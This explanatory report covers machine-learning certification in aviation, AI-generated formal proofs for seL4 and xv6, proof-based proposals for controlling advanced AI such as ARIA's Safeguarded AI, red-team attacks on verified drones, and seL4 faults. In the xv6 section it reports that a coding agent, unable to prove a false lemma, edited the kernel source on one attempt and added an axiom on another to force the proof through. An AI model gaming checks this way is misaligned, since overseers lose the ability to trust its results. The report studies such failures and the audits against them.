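As of December 2026, no learned component is publicly known to have been accepted at Level A or B. The clearest case in civil aviation is a small Level D neural network that Collins Aerospace built to recommend a cruising altitude to the pilot. It replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins chose this function partly because a bad recommendation would do little harm. Collins and the FAA have agreed in an issue paper on how to show that the network complies with the rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues treat this as proof that existing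 processes can handle machine learning, but Cofer works for Collins, and agreement on a method comes before approval of a product.

In Europe, Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that several applications were under way and that they expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of that year. EASA's September 2026 summary of its AI work lists guidance, proposals and research but no approved product. Forecasts have been optimistic before. Warwick reported in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* that Daedalean expected PilotEye, a neural network system that spots other aircraft, to be certified by early 2025.

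Researchers have gone a little further than regulators. Christensen and colleagues cite demonstrations, including a network that classifies runway signs, in which machine learning proved compatible with conventional assurance up to Level C.

The most ambitious programme under review is Merlin Pilot, which the US company Merlin is developing to fly an aircraft from takeoff to touchdown. In August, Ryan (2026) reported in *Merlin Advances Autonomous Flight System Toward Certification* that New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority had completed its third software review of the flight control computer, which directs the flight path, and the component that interprets spoken instructions from air traffic control and composes replies.

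Ryan mentions machine learning only in the second part, where it processes language, so the review is not evidence that a regulator has accepted a learned flight controller. Merlin says it has agreed with the authority on the evidence needed to evaluate the language processing, but this too is an agreement on method rather than a certificate.

The learned part still has some influence on the flight, because the communication system converts spoken headings, altitudes and speeds into commands for the flight control computer. If it mistakes "four thousand" for "five thousand", the aircraft could climb to the wrong altitude even if the flight control computer works flawlessly. How critical the language processing is depends on what checks the command before the aircraft follows it.

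### Process evidence without traceable requirements

Tracing code to requirements helps reviewers find unintended functions. If a piece of code doesn't trace to any requirement, the developer has to justify or remove it. Coverage measurements also help, because code that requirement-based tests don't reach may be performing an unintended function.

Neither traceability nor test coverage works as a check on a neural network, because its weights can't be traced to requirements and a single test image can give full coverage. A 2023 Collins Aerospace presentation calls the traceability objectives "irrelevant" to machine learning.

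Suppose every runway in the training data had dark tyre marks near its threshold, and the network came to depend on them. A newly resurfaced runway has none, so the network misses it. Even if the developers had filled all 60 combinations and kept perfect records, the tests would not have revealed the problem if the test airports had tyre marks too. In hand-written code, a reviewer could have found the rule about tyre marks and questioned it.

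In the Halldale article, the European pilots' association (ECA) argues that this lack of transparency makes "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses. It insists that AI meet the same standards as any other aircraft system.

The committee behind ED-324 accepts that nobody can trace a network's weights to functional needs. It therefore treats the network and its data processing as a single unit, and sets requirements for the unit's performance, its data and the process that produced it. According to the mefby essay, EASA's draft Issue 03 similarly uses the operational design domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can show that the network gave an answer under conditions they had declared and tested, even though they can't identify the rule behind it. This works only for conditions that somebody thought to declare, which did not include tyre marks.

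Ford, a Collins speaker, takes a simpler position in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, saying that the company verifies a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether or not it contains a neural network. That is reasonable for choosing cruising altitudes, where a poor answer wastes some fuel. At Level A, however, this approach is subject to the limits of testing that led regulators to accept process evidence.

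The objection is much weaker when a complete specification exists. Christensen and colleagues describe earlier work that built a certification argument for a collision-avoidance network backed by stored corrections. Checking that system against the full table of correct advice amounts to exhaustive testing against requirements, because the table is the specification, but no such table exists for images of runways.

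Conventional process evidence also has gaps. Holloway and Graydon found that DO-178C often gives no reason why its objectives should be enough. But airliners have flown for decades on software developed under DO-178C and its predecessors, and learning assurance has no comparable record. Starting at Levels C and D is a sensible way to build one, though years of good advice from networks about cruising altitudes would be weak evidence that a network can land an aircraft.

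## The view that AI-written proofs will extend verification to AI systems

Proof is rare in control software partly because it takes so much work. The first correctness proof of seL4 took 11 person-years. Some researchers think AI is making proofs about ordinary software easy to produce. Others go further and think proof can then keep powerful AI systems safe as they act in the physical world. The evidence that AI makes proofs easy to produce became strong in 2026, but most of it has little bearing on whether proof can keep AI systems safe.

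### Accepting proofs from an untrusted author

Factoring 8,051 by hand takes some work, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 = 8,051, no matter who found the factors. Proofs are similar. Proof assistants such as Isabelle and Rocq contain a small checker that tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by one of a short list of rules. An AI model may write a thousand wrong proofs before a right one, but the checker rejects the wrong ones.

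The checker establishes only that the stated theorem follows from the stated assumptions. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks using software tools, is asked to prove that the earlier division function is correct for every nonzero divisor. It can't, because the result does not fit for one pair of inputs. But it could restrict the theorem to positive divisors or add an axiom that the result always fits, and the checker would accept the proof in either case.

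*ProsaBuddy* (2026) describes agents that write Rocq proofs about whether real-time programs meet their deadlines. A separate script checks that the theorem is unchanged and that the proof does not bypass it, because neither an agent's report nor a successful compilation counts as evidence of a finished proof. The script has not been proved correct, so it is part of the trusted computing base, along with Rocq's checker. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) applies the same rule to encryption code. The program that directs the agents accepts their work only when the verifier passes it and no unproved placeholders remain.

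These audits can't detect a theorem that people stated badly, such as one that a kernel could satisfy by always running the idle thread.

### Success rates on seL4's proofs

seL4's thousands of finished theorems make a convenient test, because researchers can hide a proof and ask an AI system to write a new one. Zhang, Lu and Duan (2024), in *Selene*, built the first such benchmark, and *FVEL* (2024) followed with a larger set. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained AutoReal, a model small enough to run on a company's own computers. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, present the system known as Stepwise.

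| System | Published | seL4 theorems tested | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selene, using GPT-4 | January 2024 | 340, chosen for their short proofs | 27% |
| FVEL | June 2024 | 1,077 | 8% |
| AutoReal | February 2026 | 660 | 52% |
| Stepwise | March 2026 | about 2,800 | 78% |

The theorem sets differ, so the rates are not directly comparable. He and colleagues ran the two older methods on their own set, where Selene's proved 5.6% of the theorems, FVEL's 7.8%, and Stepwise 77.6%. Sledgehammer, a proof-search tool that uses no language model, proved 40.3%. Ordinary automation could therefore already prove much of what Stepwise proved.

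Stepwise builds a proof one step at a time. A small language model generates 128 possible next steps, and Isabelle tries each of them. The system repairs some of the steps that fail, such as by replacing the name of a lemma that doesn't exist with the closest real one. It then discards any position for which other tools find a counterexample, because a false statement can't be proved, and continues from the most promising position that remains. For one theorem about adding signed integers, the model generated 8,445 steps. About 44% led to positions the system had already reached, and just over half of the rest led to false statements, which left roughly a quarter to explore. If the search fails, Stepwise runs Sledgehammer as a last attempt.

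Stepwise did much worse on long proofs. It proved only about 20% of the theorems whose human proofs exceed ten lines, and the theorems it proved account for 36% of the human-written proof lines in the test. The test also supplied each theorem and a library of already proved lemmas, whereas seL4's developers had to work out those statements, including the invariants, themselves.

However, Stepwise used models with at most 7 billion parameters, which are very small by 2026 standards. General-purpose models do well on similar work. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) reports that the best combination of model and agent solved over 80% of 849 proof tasks from eight projects verified with Verus, the tool used for the Rust kernels mentioned earlier. The models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

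### A whole operating system in 102 days

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) directed many copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to verify a complete operating system rather than single theorems. They chose xv6, a small Unix-like system used for teaching. Its kernel was not designed for verification and has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, including a file system and device drivers.

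The proof covers the boot code, the assembly code, devices that write straight to memory, and several cores running at once, all of which seL4's proofs assume or leave out. It applies to the compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The main theorem describes what a user can see. For example, if someone types the command "echo hello world", the system may print only "hello world" or one of a list of error messages.

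The work took 102 days, which is about seven person-months even if both researchers worked on it full time. The kernel is not much smaller than seL4. But they built on an existing model of RISC-V processors and an existing logic for concurrent programs, and they proved fewer kinds of property. The theorem doesn't rule out leaks between programs. It also doesn't guarantee that xv6 ever prints anything, let alone that it meets deadlines, which a flight computer would need guaranteed.

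The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of the kernel, compared with just over 20 for seL4. The length matters less than it would for a human-written proof, because people don't have to read or maintain it. Each time the researchers changed the kernel and recompiled it, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours.

The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, ten of them in the kernel. It also exposed a bug in the official RISC-V model that let one core restore a memory-table entry another core had just cleared. If this bug had gone unnoticed, the proof would have applied to a processor that behaves differently from the one its designers intended.

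One of the kernel bugs led an agent to cheat. The agent had to prove that when xv6 creates a file, no other program can interfere with the record it has just reserved. This was false, because xv6 could mark a record as free while still using it. On one attempt the agent changed the kernel's source code to make the proof work, and on another it added an axiom. The researchers noticed the first change because the agent could not alter the official code, and the second because an automatic report lists every axiom behind the main theorem.

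A different mistake got past the checker. One theorem was supposed to show that files survive a power failure, but it assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk. An agent had recorded this problem in a long design document, and the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether all the projects were finished.

People still did much of the thinking. Agents have made proofs much easier to write, but they have helped less with deciding what to prove. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found agents poor at inventing abstractions and at reasoning about concurrency. Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to a proof, and the researchers had to discard its work and state the goal more precisely. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

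Defence contractors are also starting to use agents for such work. PROVERS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, includes a Collins Aerospace project to build development tools for seL4 around HAMR, the monitor-generating tool set mentioned earlier. According to the seL4 Foundation's summit abstracts, agents in this project write models, contracts, code and tests, while people make design decisions and audit the results at set points. The abstracts give no figures for speed or success. They also describe how Galois verified an Ethernet driver for a deployed system, but they credit this to CN, a tool for verifying C code that matured under PROVERS, rather than to AI.

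If proofs became easier to produce, an aircraft maker could use AI to write flight control software without letting a neural network fly the aircraft. Easier proofs would also weaken O'Dowd's objection that AI is too erratic to write critical code. The maker would still need a specification, which is much harder to write for recognising a runway than for keeping partitions separate.

### Proposals to prove AI systems safe

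In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed proof as the way to control artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Under their scheme, chips would run only programs that came with a proof of safety. Drones and DNA synthesis machines would require proofs too, which would block a terrorist group with a capable AI at every stage of making and releasing a virus. They argued that even a more intelligent AI could not get around this, because it could not prove a false theorem.

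Tegmark describes one possible route in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. Researchers trained a neural network to add numbers, and an automatic method turned what the network had learned into a short Python program. They then proved, in the verification language Dafny, that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. It works because addition can be written as a short program, which may not be true of tasks such as detecting a deer.

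David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more general framework in 2024, which they called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- The **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

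A small power grid shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a neural network controls a battery on an island whose grid should run at 50 Hz. Let x be the frequency's distance from 50 Hz, u the power in megawatts that the battery supplies (negative when it is charging), and w the surplus from everything else on the grid. In this invented world model, the frequency one second later is

x′ = x + 0.01(u + w)

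The battery can supply or absorb up to 30 MW, and w stays between −20 and 20 MW. The specification requires the frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz, so x must stay between −0.5 and 0.5. To keep the next value of x at or below 0.5 even in the worst case, the network must choose

u ≤ 30 − 100x

At 50.5 Hz, for example, the battery must absorb at least 20 MW. A matching condition covers the lower limit. The verifier has to prove that the network meets both conditions for every x in the range, which current tools could easily do for a small network.

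Now a 60 MW generator fails. The battery can replace only half the lost power, so the frequency falls by 0.3 Hz each second and reaches 49.4 Hz after two seconds. The proof was valid, but it assumed that w would never go below −20 MW.

### The gap between a model and the world

Critics of these proposals argue that the same problem affects every proof about the physical world, because a proof applies only to a model of that world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory exhaustively checked the logic of a computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars. The check could rule out errors in the computer's design but not a short circuit, and it did not prove that the rover would land safely.

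The critics add that nobody has accurate enough models of the dangers that most worry the proponents. Proving a DNA sequence harmless would require predicting what it does inside a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell of about two billion atoms, which was close to the limit of what was possible. A human body has around 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated, and some harm takes years to appear. Proving that a chatbot will not spread disinformation would require a model of how people react to what they read.

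Even a perfect model would need accurate starting values. If small errors in a forecast double every two days, as can happen in a chaotic system, measuring everything ten times more precisely extends the forecast by less than a week. A proof about an AI's effects over several months would depend on measurements that nobody can make.

The record so far also supports the critics. Companies have invested heavily in self-driving cars, and a proof that a car will not crash would be extremely valuable, but no one has produced one. The models those cars use only roughly approximate the road.

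Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, favours combining formal verification with other methods but thinks many papers substantially overclaim. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits of verification are fundamental and reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. That result alone is a weak objection, because verifying ReLU networks is just as hard in the worst case, yet tools often succeed in verifying them. The lack of accurate models is a more serious obstacle.

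### What proponents reply

Proponents accept many of these points but argue that the past neglect of formal methods is a poor guide to the future, because AI is becoming much better at mathematics and is also giving attackers more power. The xv6 result supports them on cost, but cheaper proofs do not make a model of the human body more accurate.

Their second reply is that a guarantee can be a probability. If the island's generator fails about once in ten years, the chance of failure on a given day is about 1 in 3,650, and a proof could show that the risk of leaving the frequency limits is no higher than that. If engineers know only that it fails between once a year and once in ten years, they have to use the worse figure, 1 in 365. Stating this risk is more honest than ignoring generator failures. But the failure rate comes from past records, so the guarantee is only as good as those records,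 and there may be none for a new kind of danger.

In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme on these ideas, Ammann suggests limiting the risk relative to that of doing nothing. Without the battery, the island's frequency would have fallen by 0.6 Hz in the first second, so the controller did not cause the failure. This is a fair way to judge the controller, though the islanders may still lose power.

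Ammann also proposes software that checks during operation whether observations still fit the model. On the island, this software could detect the missing 60 MW within a second, but the frequency would leave its limits a second later. The warning would help only if something else could act at once, for instance by disconnecting some customers.

The most persuasive reply is to concentrate on narrow, engineered systems such as grids and factories, whose parts people designed and can measure. Even models of engineered systems contain mistakes. xv6's verifiers found one in the RISC-V model, and according to the seL4 summit abstracts, datasheets for hardware devices are often incorrect or incomplete. Still, engineers can find and correct such errors one by one. But this narrower focus leaves out most of what Tegmark and Omohundro claimed, since a guarantee about a battery does nothing to prevent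 the misuse of a DNA synthesis machine.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was supposed to provide the largest practical test of the framework. It began in 2024 under Dalrymple and originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI systems. ARIA compared the guarantees it hoped for with those expected of nuclear power and passenger aviation. One part of the programme would build the mathematical tools, another would develop AI to use them, and a third would apply the results to real systems.

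In November 2025 the programme dropped the second part and moved the £18 million set aside for it to the tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon acquire the necessary skills anyway. He suggested a verified firewall as a first demonstration, to protect the internet connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

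ARIA next changed the third part, cancelling a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turning to cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. Existing projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, continue to their planned end. Nora Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and he remains an adviser. A call for proposals that closed on 1 July 2026 sought teams to build and verify security-critical components, and others to attack them. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

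ARIA's stated reasons for these changes were the speed of AI progress and the need for stronger cybersecurity, and Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA was not responding to any proof that guarantees about physical systems are impossible. But the changes move the programme away from proving that AI systems act safely in the world and towards using AI to prove software correct. It will therefore produce less evidence on whether AI systems can be proved to act safely, which is the claim that most needs evidence.

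Ammann still hopes to reach physical control later, with designs much like Simplex. She expects people to concentrate on auditing specifications and assumptions as AI takes over writing proofs, and the programme is funding tools to help them find hidden assumptions and unexpected cases. Such tools would need to catch cases like the xv6 theorem about power failures.

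## How much safety and security a verified kernel delivers in practice

O'Dowd and the engineers who favour runtime assurance both want a very reliable kernel at the bottom of the system, but they disagree about how much it helps the software running on top, most of which has not been formally verified. Professional attackers have tested this directly, and the kernel's defect record and several failures of airliner systems also provide useful evidence.

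### The HACMS attacks

The most informative attacks took place in High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who managed the programme, describe it in *The HACMS program* (2017). Engineers rebuilt the software of a hobby quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. A "red team" of professional hackers attacked both aircraft before the rebuild and again after each of three phases. The team came from the research firm Draper and the security testing company AIS, according to Aviation Today's *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research* (2016).

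The red team had all the source code and design documents, and six weeks for each of the first three assessments. The rules excluded physical access and attacks on the hardware, because DARPA was most worried about remote attacks that could hit many vehicles at once.

The red team easily defeated the original software. It connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, describes the rebuild from the engineers' side. It reports that the red team compromised the Little Bird within an hour, through configuration and memory problems in third-party components.

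In the first phase, the engineers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software, including flight control and communication, in Ivory, a language designed to rule out memory errors. They also proved that the quadcopter discards any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials. The new version supported only about 80% of the original's satellite-guided navigation, but in six weeks the red team found no way to disrupt it by radio. The quadcopter did not yet run seL4, so the kernel did not contribute to this result.

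The second phase tested the kernel. The engineers added a separate mission computer to the quadcopter to handle communication, and ran seL4 on it with two partitions. One held the verified code that communicates with the ground station, and the other held an ordinary Linux system with unverified camera software. They set up the Little Bird similarly. Then they gave the red team full administrator control of the Linux partition, which is like giving an attacker control of the logger on the example flight computer.

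After six weeks, the red team had not broken out of the partition or disturbed either aircraft's flight. In one test, it attacked from inside the partition while the quadcopter was in the air. It destroyed the camera software, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

In the third phase, the Little Bird faced two in-flight attacks from on board. In one, a rigged device in a USB socket injected a virus that tried to spread from the data-logging software and disable the camera. In the other, malicious camera software tried to reroute the helicopter into airspace that was off limits for the test. The rebuilt software stopped both. It included a geofence, which is a monitor that overrides other commands to keep the aircraft inside a set area. seL4 protected the geofence from tampering, and runtime assurance depends on this kind of protected monitor.

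In its final report, quoted by Cofer and colleagues, the red team said it found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the verified components it assessed, and called the aircraft "resilient against most forms of attack".

### How much credit the proofs deserve

HACMS compared each aircraft before and after a rebuild that changed almost everything, including the programming language, the operating system and the communication software. The original quadcopter's radio link was unencrypted, so encrypting it would have prevented some of the attacks without any proofs. A fairer test would have included a third aircraft, rebuilt just as carefully but without formal methods.

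The attack from inside the Linux partition is the best evidence about the kernel, because little besides seL4 separated the attackers from the rest of the mission computer. But the attack tested isolation that nobody had fully proved. The quadcopter's mission computer had a 32-bit Arm processor and ran Linux in a virtual machine, and for that version of seL4 the Foundation still lists a correctness proof but no integrity or confidentiality proof.

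Other important parts had no proof either. The Little Bird's flight control computer ran VxWorks, a conventional commercial operating system, because the hardware required it. The engineers accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight control computer and the outside world. Most of the tool that assembled the finished software from the design was also unverified.

Darren Cofer, who led the work at Rockwell Collins, made a much stronger claim in Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017). He said the team had proofs that its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker". He is more careful in his own paper, which assumes that an authorised user may give any command, including one that destroys the aircraft, so an attacker who steals that user's identity can do the same. The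 paper also accepts that attackers can always jam the radio. These limits are sensible for a research project, but an air force would still call both of them vulnerabilities.

The US Army's later *CORRECT BY CONSTRUCTION FOR LSCOA* overstates the results when it says HACMS "proved unequivocally" that the two aircraft could be protected from attack. A failed attack cannot prove this, however good the attackers are. The results have still persuaded military customers to use formal methods more widely. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* announces that the US Air Force will use them in its MQ-9 Reaper drone programme.

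### The drone at DEF CON

In August 2021 DARPA let anyone at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, attack the quadcopter. According to Aerospace Village's *DEFCON 29*, the programme for the conference's aviation section, visitors received Wi-Fi access to an isolated virtual machine on the mission computer. They had to break out of it and read or change the encryption keys that protected the drone's radio link. The workshops ran six hours a day for two days, and the drone could not fly.

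A video showed attackers taking over a drone that ran conventional software. They got in through an unpatched flaw in its camera software, overwrote the keys and flew the drone back to their own base.

DARPA's programme manager told Air Force Magazine that nobody managed this on the verified drone (*DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*). Visitors could still crash the camera software or the whole virtual machine, but ground controllers could restart it remotely. The magazine called the software "unhackable", and Heiser wrote in *seL4 defeats DEF CON hackers* (2021) that the kernel had beaten the hackers "comprehensively". Neither source states how many people tried or how long they spent.

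Some invented numbers show how much a failed attack should count for. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a system has an exploitable flaw, and that a red team with the source code and six weeks would find such a flaw 80% of the time. If the red team finds nothing, the chance that a flaw exists falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

Now suppose that conference visitors with a few hours would find the flaw only 10% of the time. If they fail, the chance falls only to

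(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%

The DEF CON result is therefore weak evidence. The HACMS result is much stronger, but a hostile government could spend years on an attack instead of six weeks. Neither trial can support a failure-rate claim anywhere near aviation's one-in-a-billion target.

### Faults that the proofs did not cover

The 2026 audit of seL4, for version 17.0.0, concentrated on code that runs in verified configurations but that the proofs do not cover. The release also fixed problems in unverified configurations. The seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting several of the issues.

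Examples of such faults appear in the notes for three earlier releases, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024), *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) and *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026).

| Fault | Fixed in | Versions affected | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid pointer when passing an interrupt to a virtual machine | 13.0.0 | multicore Arm with virtual machines, unverified | system crash |
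| Erased memory not cleared all the way to main memory | 13.0.0 | some Arm chips | old data still readable |
| Wrong records for virtual processors | 14.0.0 | x86 with virtual machines, unverified | system crash |
| Kernel could jump to an address chosen by an attacker | 16.0.0 | 64-bit x86 with virtual machines, unverified | attacker's code runs with full privilege |
| One register not kept separate between virtual machines | 16.0.0 | Arm with virtual machines, including verified versions | one machine could change a value in another |
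| No check that a page was still in use before a cache operation | 16.0.0 | 32-bit Arm without virtual machines, including verified versions | system crash |

The last fault let a program crash a kernel whose developers had proved that it would never crash. A program can ask the kernel to update or clear the cached copies of a page of memory. The program's capability for the page records the address where the page was last mapped. A program with enough authority could map a page and then remove the page table that made the address valid. If it then requested a cache operation, the kernel used the outdated address without checking it. The processor raised an error inside the kernel, and the whole system stopped.

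The fault was in every earlier version of seL4 for 32-bit Arm without virtual machine support, including one of the most fully verified configurations. The proofs did not rule it out because they assume that the kernel's cache operations are correct, one of the assumptions listed earlier. The theorem was still true, but the kernel did not meet its conditions.

The Foundation rates the fault as critical, though many systems were safe from it in practice. Systems built with the standard seL4 tools do not give their components the capabilities that the attack needs. The logger on the example flight computer could not have caused the crash if it held only its own memory and a message channel, but a component trusted to hand out raw memory could have.

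The register fault shows how little the DEF CON trial could reveal. Nobody could hack the drone, yet its kernel probably contained the fault. The release notes list every earlier version for 32-bit Arm with virtual machine support as affected, and the drone ran that kind of system. The fault would hardly have helped the visitors, because it affects only a register used by guest operating systems, and the keys were outside the virtual machine.

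Extending the proofs is one way to find more of these faults. Two people independently found an error in the handling of virtual timers while working on the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm with virtual machine support. The proofs of the mixed-criticality version exposed several of the problems fixed in release 16.0.0.

### The same pattern in other verified software

Other verified systems have also had most of their bugs outside the proofs. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues examined three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, that keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results:

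- 11 were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved program to the operating system and the network. In Verdi, for example, an error in packaging requests let a client inject extra commands.
- Three were in the specifications.
- Two were in the verification tools. An interruption at the wrong moment could make one tool accept an incorrect program.

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs, none of them in the proved protocols, which are the hardest part of such systems to get right. It also presents a tool that tests the interface between verified and unverified code and could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

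A much larger test of compilers gave a similar result. Fisher and colleagues report that the computer scientist John Regehr used randomly generated programs to find 325 bugs in C compilers. A few were in CompCert, the compiler with a correctness proof, but they were in a part the proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware. Six processor-years of testing revealed none of the kinds of errors in CompCert's verified core that Regehr's team had found in every other compiler.

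This makes proof more valuable than the list of seL4 faults might suggest. It seems to remove nearly all the errors in the code it covers, and engineers can look for the rest by checking the proof's assumptions. They still have to do that checking, and seL4's cache fault remained for 17 years after the first proof.

### Failures that a correct kernel would not have prevented

The HACMS attacks failed because the camera software had no authority over flight control. In the following four cases, either the faulty function was authorized to do what it did, or wrong data reached a function through a route the design allowed.

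Two **Boeing 737 MAX** aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. A flight control function called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The requirements let MCAS act on a single sensor and activate again after the pilots had counteracted it. The sensor was wrong on both flights. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated an unintended activation as "major", two steps below catastrophic, on the assumption that pilots would quickly counteract it. A verified kernel would still have given MCAS its processor time and delivered its commands on time. A proof that MCAS met its requirements could also have succeeded, because the software did meet them.

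**The Boeing 787** had a software fault in its generator control units. In a 2015 safety directive, the FAA warned that a counter in each unit would overflow after 248 days of continuous power and shut the unit down. This fits a signed 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second, which overflows after 2³¹ / 8,640,000 ≈ 248.6 days. If the four main units had been switched on together, the aircraft could have lost all its AC power, even in flight. Laboratory testing revealed the problem, and the FAA ordered airlines to switch the power off periodically until a software fix was ready. The four units were separate hardware, which is stronger isolation than any kernel provides, but they would still have failed together because they ran the same program. A proof about the program itself could have revealed the overflow, just as the division proof revealed its one bad pair of inputs.

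A kernel proof assumes that memory keeps its contents, so it does not protect against radiation that corrupts data. In October 2025, a JetBlue A320 suddenly pitched down on a flight from Mexico, injuring passengers. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and an urgent recall in November required a software change or, in some cases, new hardware for about 6,000 A320-family aircraft. If radiation changes a number in flight control's own partition, the kernel cannot detect that the new value is wrong. Protection has to come from error-correcting memory, computers that check each other, or software that rejects implausible values. For most of the aircraft, the remedy was an earlier version of the software, so the way software handles its data can make a difference.

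**Forged messages** can get past a kernel because they arrive on a permitted channel. *Researchers Hack An Airline Analog* (Guthrie, 2026) summarises work from the 2026 USENIX Security conference on ARINC 429, a standard for the data lines between aircraft computers. Each line has only one legitimate transmitter, but an attacker's device on the same line can overpower it. On a test bench with real Boeing 737 units, the researchers froze the pilots' display and changed values passing between the display unit and the flight management computer. They warn that an attacker could redirect the autopilot or alter the aircraft's weight and balance figures, though the pilots could still fly the aircraft themselves. The attack needs physical access, but the researchers designed a small Wi-Fi device that they believe someone on the ground could plug into a maintenance port in 30 to 60 seconds. A verified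 kernel in either computer would still deliver the forged messages. The remedy is to authenticate messages, as the HACMS quadcopter did on its radio link.

### What isolation can contain

Isolation protects a critical function from faulty components that have no authority over it, but not from a component that is supposed to control it and does so badly.

| Failure | Would a correct kernel contain it? | What else could help |
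|---|---|---|
| Hacked camera software in HACMS | yes | – |
| 737 MAX | no, MCAS was allowed to move the nose | better requirements, a second sensor |
| 787 generators | no, each unit was allowed to shut itself down | proof or longer tests of the unit's program |
| A320 data corruption | no, the data belonged to the flight controls | error correction, cross-checking |
| Forged messages | no, they came on a permitted channel | authentication |

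Which faults isolation can contain depends partly on the system's design. On the Little Bird, the engineers could have let the camera software set the helicopter's route directly, and seL4 would have enforced that permission too. Isolation can contain more faults when each component has as little authority as possible, but some component must always have enough authority to fly the aircraft.

If an autopilot follows the runway detector from the earlier example, a wrong runway position reaches the controls through a permitted channel. The kernel can ensure that the message arrives unaltered and on time, but whether the position is correct depends on the neural network.

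## Whether the task of a perception system can be specified

To prove that a runway detector reports the right position, somebody first has to define "right" for every image the camera might take. For a kernel, this kind of definition is routine. When a program on seL4 asks for a copy of a capability with limited rights, one line specifies the result:

rights of the copy = rights of the original ∩ rights requested

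The symbol ∩ means the rights that appear in both lists. The kernel has both lists in memory, so the condition has a definite answer for every possible call.

"Report every pedestrian" is hard to specify because a car's camera supplies a grid of brightness values, and the specification would have to pick out the grids that show a pedestrian. A definition such as "a tall region that differs from its background" would include lamp posts and leave out a person in a wheelchair. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls pixel arrays "sub-symbolic", which makes them a poor fit for logic, because logical statements refer to named things. If someone could write the exact condition, a programmer could run it as the detector, and the car would not need a neural network for the task. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) lists it as an advantage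 of neural networks that they suit problems people cannot specify in detail.

Luca Arnaboldi, a security researcher at the University of Birmingham, says in Green's *Can we trust the systems we now rely on?*, "If I can't write the spec, I can't check if the output is correct." This is slightly too strong, because a person can judge without a spec whether the network's output for one photograph is correct. But a proof has to cover every photograph the camera could take, which is more than anyone could check.

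### Local robustness

Most researchers have instead proved a property that needs no definition of a pedestrian. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) explains that nobody had worked out how to describe the relevant set of images, so research largely relied on properties such as local robustness. This means that the label must not change when each pixel changes by at most a small amount, ε. If the network gives photograph p the label c, the condition is:

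if |xᵢ − pᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, then the network also gives image x the label c

This suits the verification tools described earlier, which check that a function stays positive throughout a box of inputs. Here the function is the score for c minus the highest score for any other label.

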